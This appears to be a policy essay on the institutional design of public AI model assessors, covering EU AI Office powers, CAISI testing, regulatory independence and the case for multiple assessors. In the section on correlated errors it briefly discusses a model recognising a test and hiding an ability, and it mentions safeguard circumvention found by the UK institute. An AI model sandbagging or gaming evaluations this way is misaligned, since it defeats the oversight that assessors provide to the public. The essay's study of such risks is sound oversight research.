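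An alert that reaches the AI Office can lead to increasingly forceful measures. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request documents and information by a stated deadline. Under *Article 92*, the Office can evaluate the model, particularly after an alert, with access that may extend to source code. It can also appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to carry out the evaluation. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers a satisfactory remedy during talks, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

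The Commission does not have to use these powers, because Article 90 says only that it "may" act on an alert. Recital 163, part of the Act's introductory text, says that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", which suggests a stronger expectation, but recitals do not create duties. The Office has to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. Requiring the Office to publish those reasons, with confidential details removed, would bring the procedure closer to the American rule on transport safety and add very little burden.

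Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. One set asked about safety, security and independent external evaluations. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. No qualified alert from the panel appears to have become public so far.

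### CAISI testing and the missed deadline

OpenAI proposed a different arrangement for the United States in a June 2026 blueprint. Khan (2026) annotates it line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to test the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The developer would decide, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

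This resembles the transport board's position, except that the company answering the recommendation also wants to sell the product. Khan thinks disclosure and liability for severe harm would together be workable for most of what the blueprint covers, but weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo one. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in keeping the decision, but the blueprint would still go beyond current American law by making the tests compulsory and the findings public.

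The rule on deadlines is harder to defend. CAISI would have a fixed period for each test, and if it missed the deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or other resources, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the testing requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest. If developers submitted ten models and CAISI could test only eight in time, two would be released untested, and they might be the two most difficult to assess. A developer with something to hide could submit its model in a busy month or answer CAISI's questions slowly. Khan mentions a draft bill that implies funding of about $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's present budget, but she expects the shortage of expert staff to be a bigger constraint than computing power.

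The opposite default, barring a model from sale until CAISI has finished, also has problems, because an understaffed or hostile agency could block the model indefinitely without making a decision that the developer could challenge. Khan accepts that there is real value in not letting a single government censor stand between a company and its customers. She suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

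Suppose, again with invented figures, that one model in 20 has a flaw like the one in the worked example, with an expected loss of $300 million, and that testing would catch it in time. The average expected loss from releasing an untested model is then $15 million, so an extension is worth it if it costs the developer less than that. The default rule, like a threshold, depends on somebody's view of what safety is worth, and a legislature should settle it openly.

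American merger law contains a compromise. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If the authorities do nothing, the merger can go ahead. If they ask for more information, the wait normally extends until 30 days after the companies have supplied it. To block the merger, they generally have to persuade a court. An AI law could copy the extension and start the waiting period only when the developer has submitted everything on a published list. It could also limit the agency to one request for more information, so that the agency couldn't extend the wait forever.

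Anthropic published its framework eight days after OpenAI's. Khan describes it as a testing regime modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The assessment would therefore have consequences that OpenAI's version lacks, and developers would need a way to contest them.

### Appeals and inaction

A developer that thinks a finding is wrong should be able to challenge it quickly. Disputes about facts, such as whether the testers counted correctly, could go to a second assessor with access to the original logs. Disputes about values, such as how much money a delay is worth, need a different forum. A court can check that the authority followed its own rules and gave reasons, but a judge is no better placed than the authority to make that kind of judgment.

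The law also has to specify whether a delay stays in force during an appeal. Suspending it for a six-month appeal gives the developer most of what it wanted even if it loses, but keeping it in force may cause a developer with a valid appeal to lose the market. In the EU, a court challenge does not normally suspend a Commission decision, though a judge can order a suspension. For frontier models, deciding the appeal within two or three weeks would help more than either default.

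Appeals tend to correct wrongful delays but not wrongful clearances. A developer has money and a strong reason to fight a wrongful delay. When an authority wrongly clears a model, the people who might suffer usually don't know they are at risk, and nobody appeals on their behalf. The law could let the assessor ask the authority once to reconsider, and require the authority to answer in writing.

Sometimes the authority makes no decision, so there is nothing to appeal. American courts can compel an agency to take action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this to specific actions that the law requires an agency to take. A court could therefore enforce a statute saying that the authority "shall decide within 14 days" of receiving a finding, but could do little if the statute said only that the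 authority "may" act.

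## Keeping the government's own interests out of the assessment

A public assessor can have a conflict of interest without taking any money from a developer. Governments promote their own AI companies against foreign rivals and buy those companies' products. Their armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, and their leaders depend on voters and donors who have a stake in it. These interests can give a government reason not to want an honest finding, and a court can't change that by ordering an authority to make a decision.

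The American military is an eager customer for AI. On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, on the aim of "decisive military superiority across every domain". An official with that aim has a reason to blame the 30% success rate in the practice-network example on a badly built network. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a scornful article, reports that Google, Apple and Meta donated to Donald Trump's White House ballroom and that technology companies want contracts from his administration.

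A government can also want a developer to fail. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman* (2026), the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic in June, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. The same department houses CAISI, which tests Anthropic's models. A developer might reasonably worry about how officials would use a bad test result, so an independent assessor protects developers as well as the public.

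### The Atomic Energy Commission, 1974

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. In 1957 the commission published an estimate that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory updated the estimate for larger reactors in 1964 and 1965, and estimated as many as 45,000 deaths. The commission argued that a worst case without a probability would mislead people, and it released the update only in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

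The division of the US Atomic Energy Commission that was developing a new type of reactor also controlled research into the safety of existing ones, and it moved money from safety research to the new reactor. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified to doubts about emergency cooling systems. The commission's leaders had played down those doubts.

Congress abolished the commission in October 1974. It gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and responsibility for development to a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. Congress acted without a reactor disaster to prompt it, because many legislators had lost confidence in the old commission and the 1973 oil embargo had made them want one agency for energy research.

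The split ended the regulator's duty to promote nuclear power, but the NRC inherited most of its safety staff and rules. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the presidential commission that investigated found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced some of the NRC's practices. The NRC's inspector general reached a similar conclusion about Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant with the corroded reactor lid. In late 2001, more than 25 years after the split, the NRC had let the plant postpone an inspection, in large part to spare its owner the cost of an early shutdown.

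### Japan's nuclear regulator, 2012

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2007 the agency asked the power company Chubu Electric to arrange for residents to ask friendly questions at a public meeting about one of the company's plants. Chubu disclosed this in July 2011, four months after a tsunami caused three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi to melt down.

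A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the regulators and Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power to the plant. The regulators had neither told the public nor made sure that Tepco prepared for it. The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company.

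In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for five-year terms with parliament's consent, and can dismiss them only on limited grounds. The law also restricts staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power, though it allowed exceptions for the first five years. Most of the first staff came from the old agency.

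The new authority has made decisions that were very costly for powerful companies. From 2021 until December 2023, it barred Tepco from operating its largest plant because of security failures. In 2024 it fully refused a reactor restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. But in 2022 its staff held undisclosed meetings with economy ministry officials about letting reactors run for longer, before the commissioners had taken up the question. The commissioners endorsed the change by four votes to one in February 2023.

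Nobody can show that the split made the regulator stricter, because the split followed a disaster that would probably have made any Japanese regulator stricter. Japan also rewrote its safety standards soon afterwards.

### The Minerals Management Service, from 2010

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, sold leases for offshore drilling, collected roughly $13 billion a year in revenue and inspected the rigs. A 2010 report by the department's inspector general described inspectors in Louisiana who had accepted hunting trips and football tickets from oil companies. One had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with that company.

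On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting an oil spill that lasted 87 days. Within a month the interior secretary ordered the Minerals Management Service split into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. The presidential commission on the spill concluded in 2011 that the pursuit of revenue had undermined safety. It wanted a safety agency whose director would serve a fixed term, to limit political pressure.

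The department did not go that far, and all three bodies still answer to the interior secretary, who wants both the revenue and the safety. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

American waters have not had a comparable blowout since, but this is weak evidence that the split worked. The old service had one such disaster in its 28 years. If the yearly chance was 1 in 28 and the reforms did not change it, the chance of going 15 years without another would still be 58%. The government also tightened its drilling rules after the spill, so even a much longer safe period would not show which reform was responsible.

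Japan's reform was the most thorough of the three cases because it changed who appoints the regulators, who can dismiss them and where their staff can work next. Japan's record since then is also the strongest, though three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

### Where today's AI assessors sit

None of the main public AI assessors has comparable protection. CAISI, now CAISSI, is part of the standards institute NIST, which is in a department whose main job is to promote American business.

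The center's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the White House forced out the center's new director, Collin Burns, in April after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Burns had been in the job for only days. Recent employment at a developer is a real conflict of interest, and a recusal rule could have dealt with it, but Hindustan Times reports that some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

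His successor, Chris Fall, called independent measurement essential to understanding frontier AI, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). Fall resigned in July. A department official said his appointment had been interim from the start, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director, NIST Chief Raman to Serve* (2026). Arvind Raman became acting director of CAISI, two weeks after its parent institute, NIST, announced his confirmation as NIST's head (NIST, 2026).

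The center's public work shrank over the same period. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would submit new models for testing. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported a week later that the announcement had disappeared. White House officials had ordered its removal, according to Hindustan Times, and in June they stopped the center from publishing assessments.

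That dispute was partly about which officials would control testing. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more, while White House adviser David Sacks warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment. A national security memo left the center out of its section on AI threats. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has since declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under freedom of information law.

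Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders would be unlikely to detect it while the center publishes nothing.

The UK AI Security Institute has a calmer history but a similar weakness, because it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI investment. In February 2025 the department replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and simultaneously announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. It signed a similar agreement with OpenAI that July. The department is therefore seeking to work with two companies whose models its institute tests. The institute has still published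 unwelcome results, including a December 2025 report that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's directorate for communications networks, content and technology, which also funds European AI. The Office had its own unit for AI innovation when it opened. Because most leading developers are American, a European official might be tempted to judge them too harshly. Trade pressure could have the opposite effect. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

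| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's other work | Promotes American business and controls exports | Attracts AI investment and brings AI into public services | Funds and promotes European AI |
| Budget | $10 million a year, within NIST | About eight times as much, within the ministry | Within the Commission's budget |
| Fixed term for its head | No | No | No |
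| Legal right to publish findings on its own authority | No | No | No |
| Link to the legislature | Congress can ask questions and controls funding | Ministers answer to Parliament | The Commission must send Parliament an evaluation of the Office by August 2028 |

The EU's arrangement is the strongest of the three because the AI Act gives the AI Office its tasks and the EU treaties bar commissioners from taking instructions from national governments. But neither rule separates the officials who promote AI from those who enforce the Act.

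### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to recommend what role the federal government should have in regulating AI. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that the Force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies. The Force could decide the future of the bodies that test AI models, though it does not test models itself.

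The Super Intelligence Force's members represent most of the government's interests in AI. As director of national intelligence, Clayton oversees the U.S. intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which tests models and could also use them. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, one vice chair runs research at the Pentagon, and the others head the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The personnel chief, Scott Kupor, was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. Sacks takes part from outside the government.

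The Force has 120 days, until early 2027, to report to the president and his chief of staff. Its charter reportedly covers the risks of AI and the consequences of excessive regulation. It also raises the possibility of requiring AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a law would give public assessors information they now get only if a developer volunteers it.

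RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force, at its first meeting in mid-October, commissioned the president's science advisers to study three kinds of risk, including the control of models. Clayton said the members had also agreed on a way to ensure that developers carry out September's White House accord. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her objection matters for independence because a president can abolish or redirect a body that exists only by his order.

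### What *Trump v. Slaughter* decided

For most of the past century, Congress could protect the members of independent commissions by letting the president remove them only for a stated cause. For FTC commissioners, the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the restriction on removal was unconstitutional. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the restriction. According to DLA Piper (2026), the majority regarded that decision as an anomaly.

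The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone exercising it on his behalf, and that voters then know whom to blame. The majority also doubted that independence produces neutral experts, since an agency free of the president may defer more to Congress. Both points apply to AI, but voters can't hold a president responsible for what they don't know about, such as a damaging test result he has suppressed.

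Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which now appear to be on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). One of these agencies is the NRC, whose statute protects its commissioners in the same words as the FTC's. Trump had already fired an NRC commissioner in June 2025. The Court upheld the protections for Federal Reserve governors on the same day it decided *Slaughter*, but it relied on the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

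The Court left open whether Congress can protect a body that exercises no executive power. The decision's official summary cites *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) for the point that not every office has such power. In *Buckley*, the Court let an improperly appointed election commission keep its purely investigative and informative powers. An assessor that runs the 40 attempts and publishes the result might qualify, but a regulator that can block a release almost certainly would not. Separating assessment from decisions may therefore have a constitutional advantage in the United States that it lacks elsewhere.

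The advantage could disappear if Congress gave the assessor enforcement powers. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Fining a developer that withholds a model would probably count. Congress could ask another agency to impose the fines, but courts would still have to accept the distinction between assessing and enforcing, and the president might not accept it. In May 2025 Trump removed the vice chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, even though the board can only make recommendations.

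*Slaughter* also did not settle the status of "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. Earlier decisions let Congress protect some of them from removal, particularly those with limited duties and no policymaking role. The head of a small testing center might fit that description. But the Congressional Research Service warns that it is now an open question whether the president could remove such officers directly.

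### Protections that Congress can still use

A fixed term discourages a new president from routinely replacing an assessor, but it does not stop a president who is determined to do so. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but on 1 August 2025 Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. He accused her, without evidence, of manipulating them. The figures were already public. If the White House had been able to see and withhold them, it might have fired her before the public knew what they were.

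A separate budget protects an assessor from outsiders who want to cut its funding, but does little if the assessor's own director shares their aim. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than from annual votes in Congress, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head, whom Trump had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment.

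A duty to publish is probably the most useful protection after *Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies. A statute could require an assessor to publish each model's rating and the number of attempts within 30 days, while withholding dangerous detail. A fired director's replacement would have the same duty, and a court could enforce it.

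Congress could also use voting rules, which the Congressional Research Service suggests for commissions in general. It would need to choose the default carefully, because a rule that makes action difficult favours whatever happens without a vote. For example, an assessor's board might have five seats, at most three of them held by the president's party, and need four votes to withhold a rating. At least one member from outside that party would then have to agree to withhold it. If the president fired both of the members from outside the party, the remaining three could not reach four votes, and the assessor would have to publish the rating. If publication needed four votes instead, the same dismissals would prevent it.

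If an assessor also reports to the legislature, the executive branch isn't the only one to see its findings. Congress could require the assessor to send its reports to committees of both houses on the day it sends them to the White House. It could go further and put the assessor in the legislative branch, alongside the GAO. The president can't fire the GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term. Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the law, but an assessor that only reports wouldn't need to. Legislatures have their own interests too, though, and in 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment by cutting off its funding.

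Other governments face fewer legal obstacles. In 2010 Britain moved its official economic forecasts from the Treasury to the Office for Budget Responsibility, because people suspected chancellors of favouring optimistic numbers. The chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss the office's leaders. The office has still been too optimistic about productivity, but the chancellor is no longer responsible for its errors. Parliament could give the AI Security Institute the same protection without moving any of its engineers. The EU could place model testing in an agency like its food safety authority and leave enforcement with the Commission. American states can also set up their own assessors, since *Slaughter* concerns only officials who serve the president.

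### The case for staying close to ministers

An assessor with all these protections might still get little access to models. Britain's institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million and a chair who reported directly to the prime minister. Within months, the prime minister announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give the taskforce early access to their models, though no law required them to. A statistical office with no such link to the prime minister would have struggled to get the same response.

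Closeness to the government also gives an assessor knowledge that private assessors lack. OpenAI's June blueprint cites the government's classified intelligence, its experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and its secure computers. OpenAI proposes that the head of the American center report to the commerce secretary or another Cabinet-level official, and that the White House coordinate staff and support from other agencies. ABC News mentions a similar argument, that the center's new informal link to the White House could bring it prominence and perhaps more money.

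The center's experience in 2026 shows the risk of relying on this. It was part of the administration all year but still lost two directors and its ability to publish. Influence depends on whether a minister wants the assessor's findings, and ministers change their minds or leave office. A statute can guarantee access, cleared staff and secure computers more easily than influence, and an assessor can have all three without a minister being able to fire it or hold back its report.

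Nguyen and colleagues warn that an assessor that handles national security badly could become subordinate to the intelligence agencies, while one that keeps too far from them could leave dangerous abilities unexamined until an adversary reveals them. They also doubt that the public would trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. They would therefore reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protect funding for tests of effects such as the loss of privacy. Ministers could still ask the body to investigate a particular threat first, but it would also have to consider the concerns of people who don't work for them.

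## One monitoring body or several

Even a well-protected assessor can miss a danger, and a government that relies on a single assessor may not find out until somebody gets hurt. It could have several bodies check the same thing, or divide the work among them. Private assessors already tend to divide it by risk. SecureBio, for example, tests what models know about biology, while Apollo looks for scheming. Dividing it by developer would let each assessor get to know one company well, but nobody would be able to compare companies. The work is divided by country by default, because Britain, the United States and the EU each have their own testers.

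American lawmakers are moving towards several assessors. Kalkar and colleagues report that a Connecticut law of May 2026 lets the state select up to five IVOs for a pilot. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require licensed IVOs to assess large developers every six months. Kalkar and colleagues want designers to avoid unnecessary duplication, but whether duplication is necessary depends on what it is meant to prevent. A second assessor can protect against the first one hiding a danger or honestly overlooking it, but an arrangement that works well against dishonesty can be nearly useless against honest mistakes.

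### Why two regulators are harder to buy

In Tirole's model, a company pays its only supervisor to hide evidence. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that splitting the monitoring among several corruptible regulators can reduce what each gains from such deals.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one regulator sees a developer's training records, another sees its security logs, and the first has found something alarming. If the logs are clean, the first regulator's silence is worth $40 million to the developer. If the logs are alarming too, that silence is worth only $10 million, because the second regulator's report will delay the release anyway. The first regulator doesn't know what the logs show, so it can't ask for a bribe of more than $10 million and be sure the developer will accept. It costs a government much less to outbid a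 $10 million bribe than a $40 million one.

*Multiregulation and Development* (2000), a preliminary draft by Laffont and Mathieu Meleu, includes a simpler version in which both regulators look for the same fact. They published the paper as *Separation of Powers and Development* (2001). Suppose hiding a danger is worth $40 million to the developer, and there are two ways of looking for proof, each of which independently succeeds 60% of the time. A single regulator using both will find proof 84% of the time. Each time it does, the developer would pay up to $40 million for its silence, so the government must reward it at least as much for reporting the proof. On average, this costs 84% of $40 million, or $33.6 million.

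If the government gives each method to a different regulator, a regulator that finds proof can't tell whether the other has found it too. If the other has, it will report the danger, and the developer gains nothing by buying the first one's silence. The government can therefore pay nothing when both regulators report and $40 million when only one does. Exactly one finds proof 48% of the time, so the government pays an average of $19.2 million. This is $14.4 million less than with a single regulator, because the government no longer pays the $40 million in the 36% of cases where both methods find proof.

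No AI authority pays such rewards, but the same reasoning applies to other safeguards. Inspections and limits on assessors' future jobs, for example, can be less strict when an assessor has less to offer in exchange for favors.

The model assumes that regulators can hide proof but not forge it, as in Tirole's model, and that the government adjusts its payments to suit the new structure. It also assumes that each regulator must decide whether to take a bribe before learning what the other has found. If the regulators could coordinate their offers to the company, the government would have to pay as much to keep them honest as it did with one regulator. Laffont thinks the major weakness of such arguments is the assumption that regulators don't collude with each other. He also warns against having them supervise one another, because they can easily trade favours. In a field as small as AI assessment,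 peer review between organisations could create the same temptation.

More officials can also mean more people to bribe. In a 1993 model by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, several officials control one company and each sets their own bribe, so the company pays too much in total. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, accept that this argument may be convincing where institutions are weak, but object that it takes the amount at stake as given and ignores what a government could do in response.

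If both regulators in Laffont's model always see the same evidence, and the chance of finding proof stays at 84%, the second regulator adds no information. But neither can sell its silence, because the other has the same proof, so the cost of keeping them honest falls from $33.6 million to nothing. Two AI assessors reading the same logs may therefore find few extra dangers, but each makes it harder for the other to hide one.

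Hiriart and colleagues would also separate the monitors who inspect a company before an accident from those who investigate afterwards. The investigator can then expose both the company's misconduct and any corrupt deal it made with the inspector. In Canada, the Department of Transport once set aviation safety standards, licensed airlines, operated airports and investigated crashes. Concern about its independence led the government to create a separate investigation board. In March, METR tested part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. If that system later missed a serious incident, it would be better if an organisation that had not taken part in the testing led the investigation.

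Another way to divide the work is to have one body look for evidence for a project and another look for evidence against it. Laffont describes a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole in which an official rewarded for a decision stops looking once they have evidence for it, because further evidence could only undermine their case. In AI oversight, one team could try to make the AI model break into the practice network while another tried to show that the test exaggerated the danger, and each would have a reason to keep looking.

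### Duplication as insurance against mistakes

Landau (1969), in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, made the best-known case for duplication in government. He began with a flight he had taken on an airliner whose rudder developed a fault. The pilot landed by using other features of the aircraft, and Landau concluded that spare capacity made airliners both reliable and adaptable.

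He thought that public administrators had learned the opposite lesson. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) illustrates this with the planning system that Robert McNamara brought to the Pentagon in the 1960s, which sought to eliminate duplication, such as the Navy and the Air Force each building a fighter aircraft. In *The Arrogance of Optimism*, Landau and Chisholm later called efficiency the "most pernicious doctrine" ever imposed on public administration.

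Duplication can make a system much more reliable than its parts. Farnam Street quotes an example from the political scientist Jonathan Bendor about a car with two brake circuits, each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If the circuits fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100, and adding a third such circuit lowers the chance that all fail to 1 in 1,000.

The same calculation for AI assessors requires an estimate of how often they make the same mistake. For example, if two assessors each miss a dangerous capability 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it 9% of the time. The correlation between their errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the assessors always err together. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss the capability 19.5% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7), so adding the second assessor reduces the miss rate by half as much as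 it would if their errors were independent.

Each assessor also raises a false alarm on 10% of safe models. At least one of them does so on 19% of safe models if their errors are independent, and on 14.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The table applies these rates to 100 dangerous models and 1,900 safe ones, assuming that either assessor can hold up a release.

| Illustrative arrangement | Dangerous models missed, out of 100 | Safe models held up, out of 1,900 |
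|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 30 | 190 |
| Two, with independent errors | 9 | 361 |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 | 19.5 | About 276 |
| Two that always err together | 30 | 190 |

With independent errors, the second assessor catches 21 more dangerous models and holds up 171 more safe ones, or about eight safe models for each dangerous one. The second assessor is therefore worth having only if missing a dangerous model does more than about eight times as much harm as needlessly delaying a safe one. With correlated errors, both numbers halve and the ratio stays the same, but the second assessor's fee doesn't fall, so each extra catch costs more. Laffont, drawing on work by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, similarly concludes that requiring everyone's approval makes more sense when mistakes are very costly and bad projects are common.

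An authority could reduce the disruption from false alarms by ordering a retest when only one assessor objects. In many cases this would replace a long delay with a few days' work.

### Why AI assessors may miss the same things

Engineers have long known that backups can fail together. A nuclear plant's protection system can be far more likely to lose every channel to a single cause than to a separate failure in each. *When failure is an option* (Downer, 2009) argues that regulators of complex technology rely on redundancy in ways that lead to imperfect predictions of how it will work in practice.

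People working separately also tend to make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently, then ran each version on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same test cases far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, partly because the programmers had trouble with the same parts of the problem.

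AI assessors have more in common than those programmers did. Many run their tests on Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute, and use the same public benchmarks. If a benchmark omits a type of attack, every assessor that relies on it will miss that attack. Assessors' staff often trained at the same few companies, and some assessors share donors, so they may agree about which dangers deserve attention. Developers also tend to give them similar access. If every assessor gets five days with an early version of a model, none of them will see behaviour that takes two weeks to find or appears only in the final version.

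Assessors increasingly use AI to read logs, as METR and Redwood did after the Hugging Face attack. If two organisations use the same model for this, it may overlook the same evidence for both. Using different models only partly avoids this problem. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one set of benchmark questions, when two language models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The model being tested can also cause shared errors. If it recognises a test and hides an ability, it could fool every assessor that uses a similar test.

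An authority choosing a second assessor should therefore look for one that works differently, even if it is less skilled. Suppose the first assessor misses 30% of dangers and the second misses 45%, but their errors are independent. Together they miss 13.5%, compared with 19.5% for two assessors who each miss 30% and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. The authority could give one team training records and have another attack the finished model from outside, or pair machine-learning researchers with people who have investigated computer crime. Bak-Coleman's criticism of the links between members of the AI Evaluator Forum is relevant even if all the members are honest, because those links could lead them to miss the same dangers.

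### How a second assessor can make things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to add guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards might make the sites less secure, for three reasons that also apply to AI assessors.

Adding a backup can introduce a fault that defeats the whole system. Every new guard is another person who might betray the people or property they protect, as two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards did when they assassinated the Indian prime minister in 1984. Similarly, every new AI assessor could leak secret tests, attack code or a developer's data. If each of four bodies independently has a 2% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 7.8%, and any leak could expose everything if all four hold all the secrets. Giving each body a different quarter of the secrets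 would leave the chance of a leak unchanged, but a leak would expose much less, which favours dividing the work over duplicating it.

Guards may also work less hard when they expect somebody else to notice an intruder, which Sagan calls social shirking. An AI assessor with a deadline might skip a difficult test because it expects another organisation to run it. Suppose each of the two assessors relaxed until it missed 55% of dangers instead of 30%. Even if their errors were independent, about 30% of dangers would get past both, the same share that one careful assessor would miss alone.

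Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer. NASA launched the shuttle *Challenger* on an unusually cold morning in January 1986, and some of those involved were reassured by the backup seal in each joint of its booster rockets. The cold had stiffened both seals, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven. A developer whose model has passed four assessments may likewise loosen its own monitoring, even if all four teams used the same public benchmark.

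Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested the three ideas by simulating a simplified security system as guards were added. The results supported two of them, including the idea that one shared failure can defeat the system. The simulation shows that Sagan's account is coherent, but not how often these problems occur in real organisations. Some of the remedies take little effort. Naming who is responsible for each test discourages shirking, and a developer could promise not to relax its own safeguards because of an outside result.

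### What joint and parallel tests have found

The American and British government institutes have tested several of the same models, sometimes with different results. Before OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, each institute gave it a set of hacking challenges. In the American set of 40 public challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best other model tested. The British institute used 47 challenges, including 32 it had written privately. o1 solved 36% of those at the level the institute called "cybersecurity apprentice", compared with 46% for the best other model.

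The American result alone suggested that o1 was the most capable model yet at hacking, while the British result alone might have suggested nothing new. Both could have been right for the challenges each institute used. But the institutes used different challenges, tools and comparisons, so nobody could tell which of these explained the different results. The institutes could have found out by testing o1 on a few shared challenges and choosing the rest separately.

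The two institutes' work on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 was closer to a division of labour. The American institute found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute concentrated on safeguards against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Together they covered more than either would have alone, but neither confirmed the other's findings.

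In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models together, partly to learn how to run joint tests. They found that small differences in method, and even in how each hosted the model, could affect the results. Some disagreements between AI assessors may therefore come from how they set up their tests.

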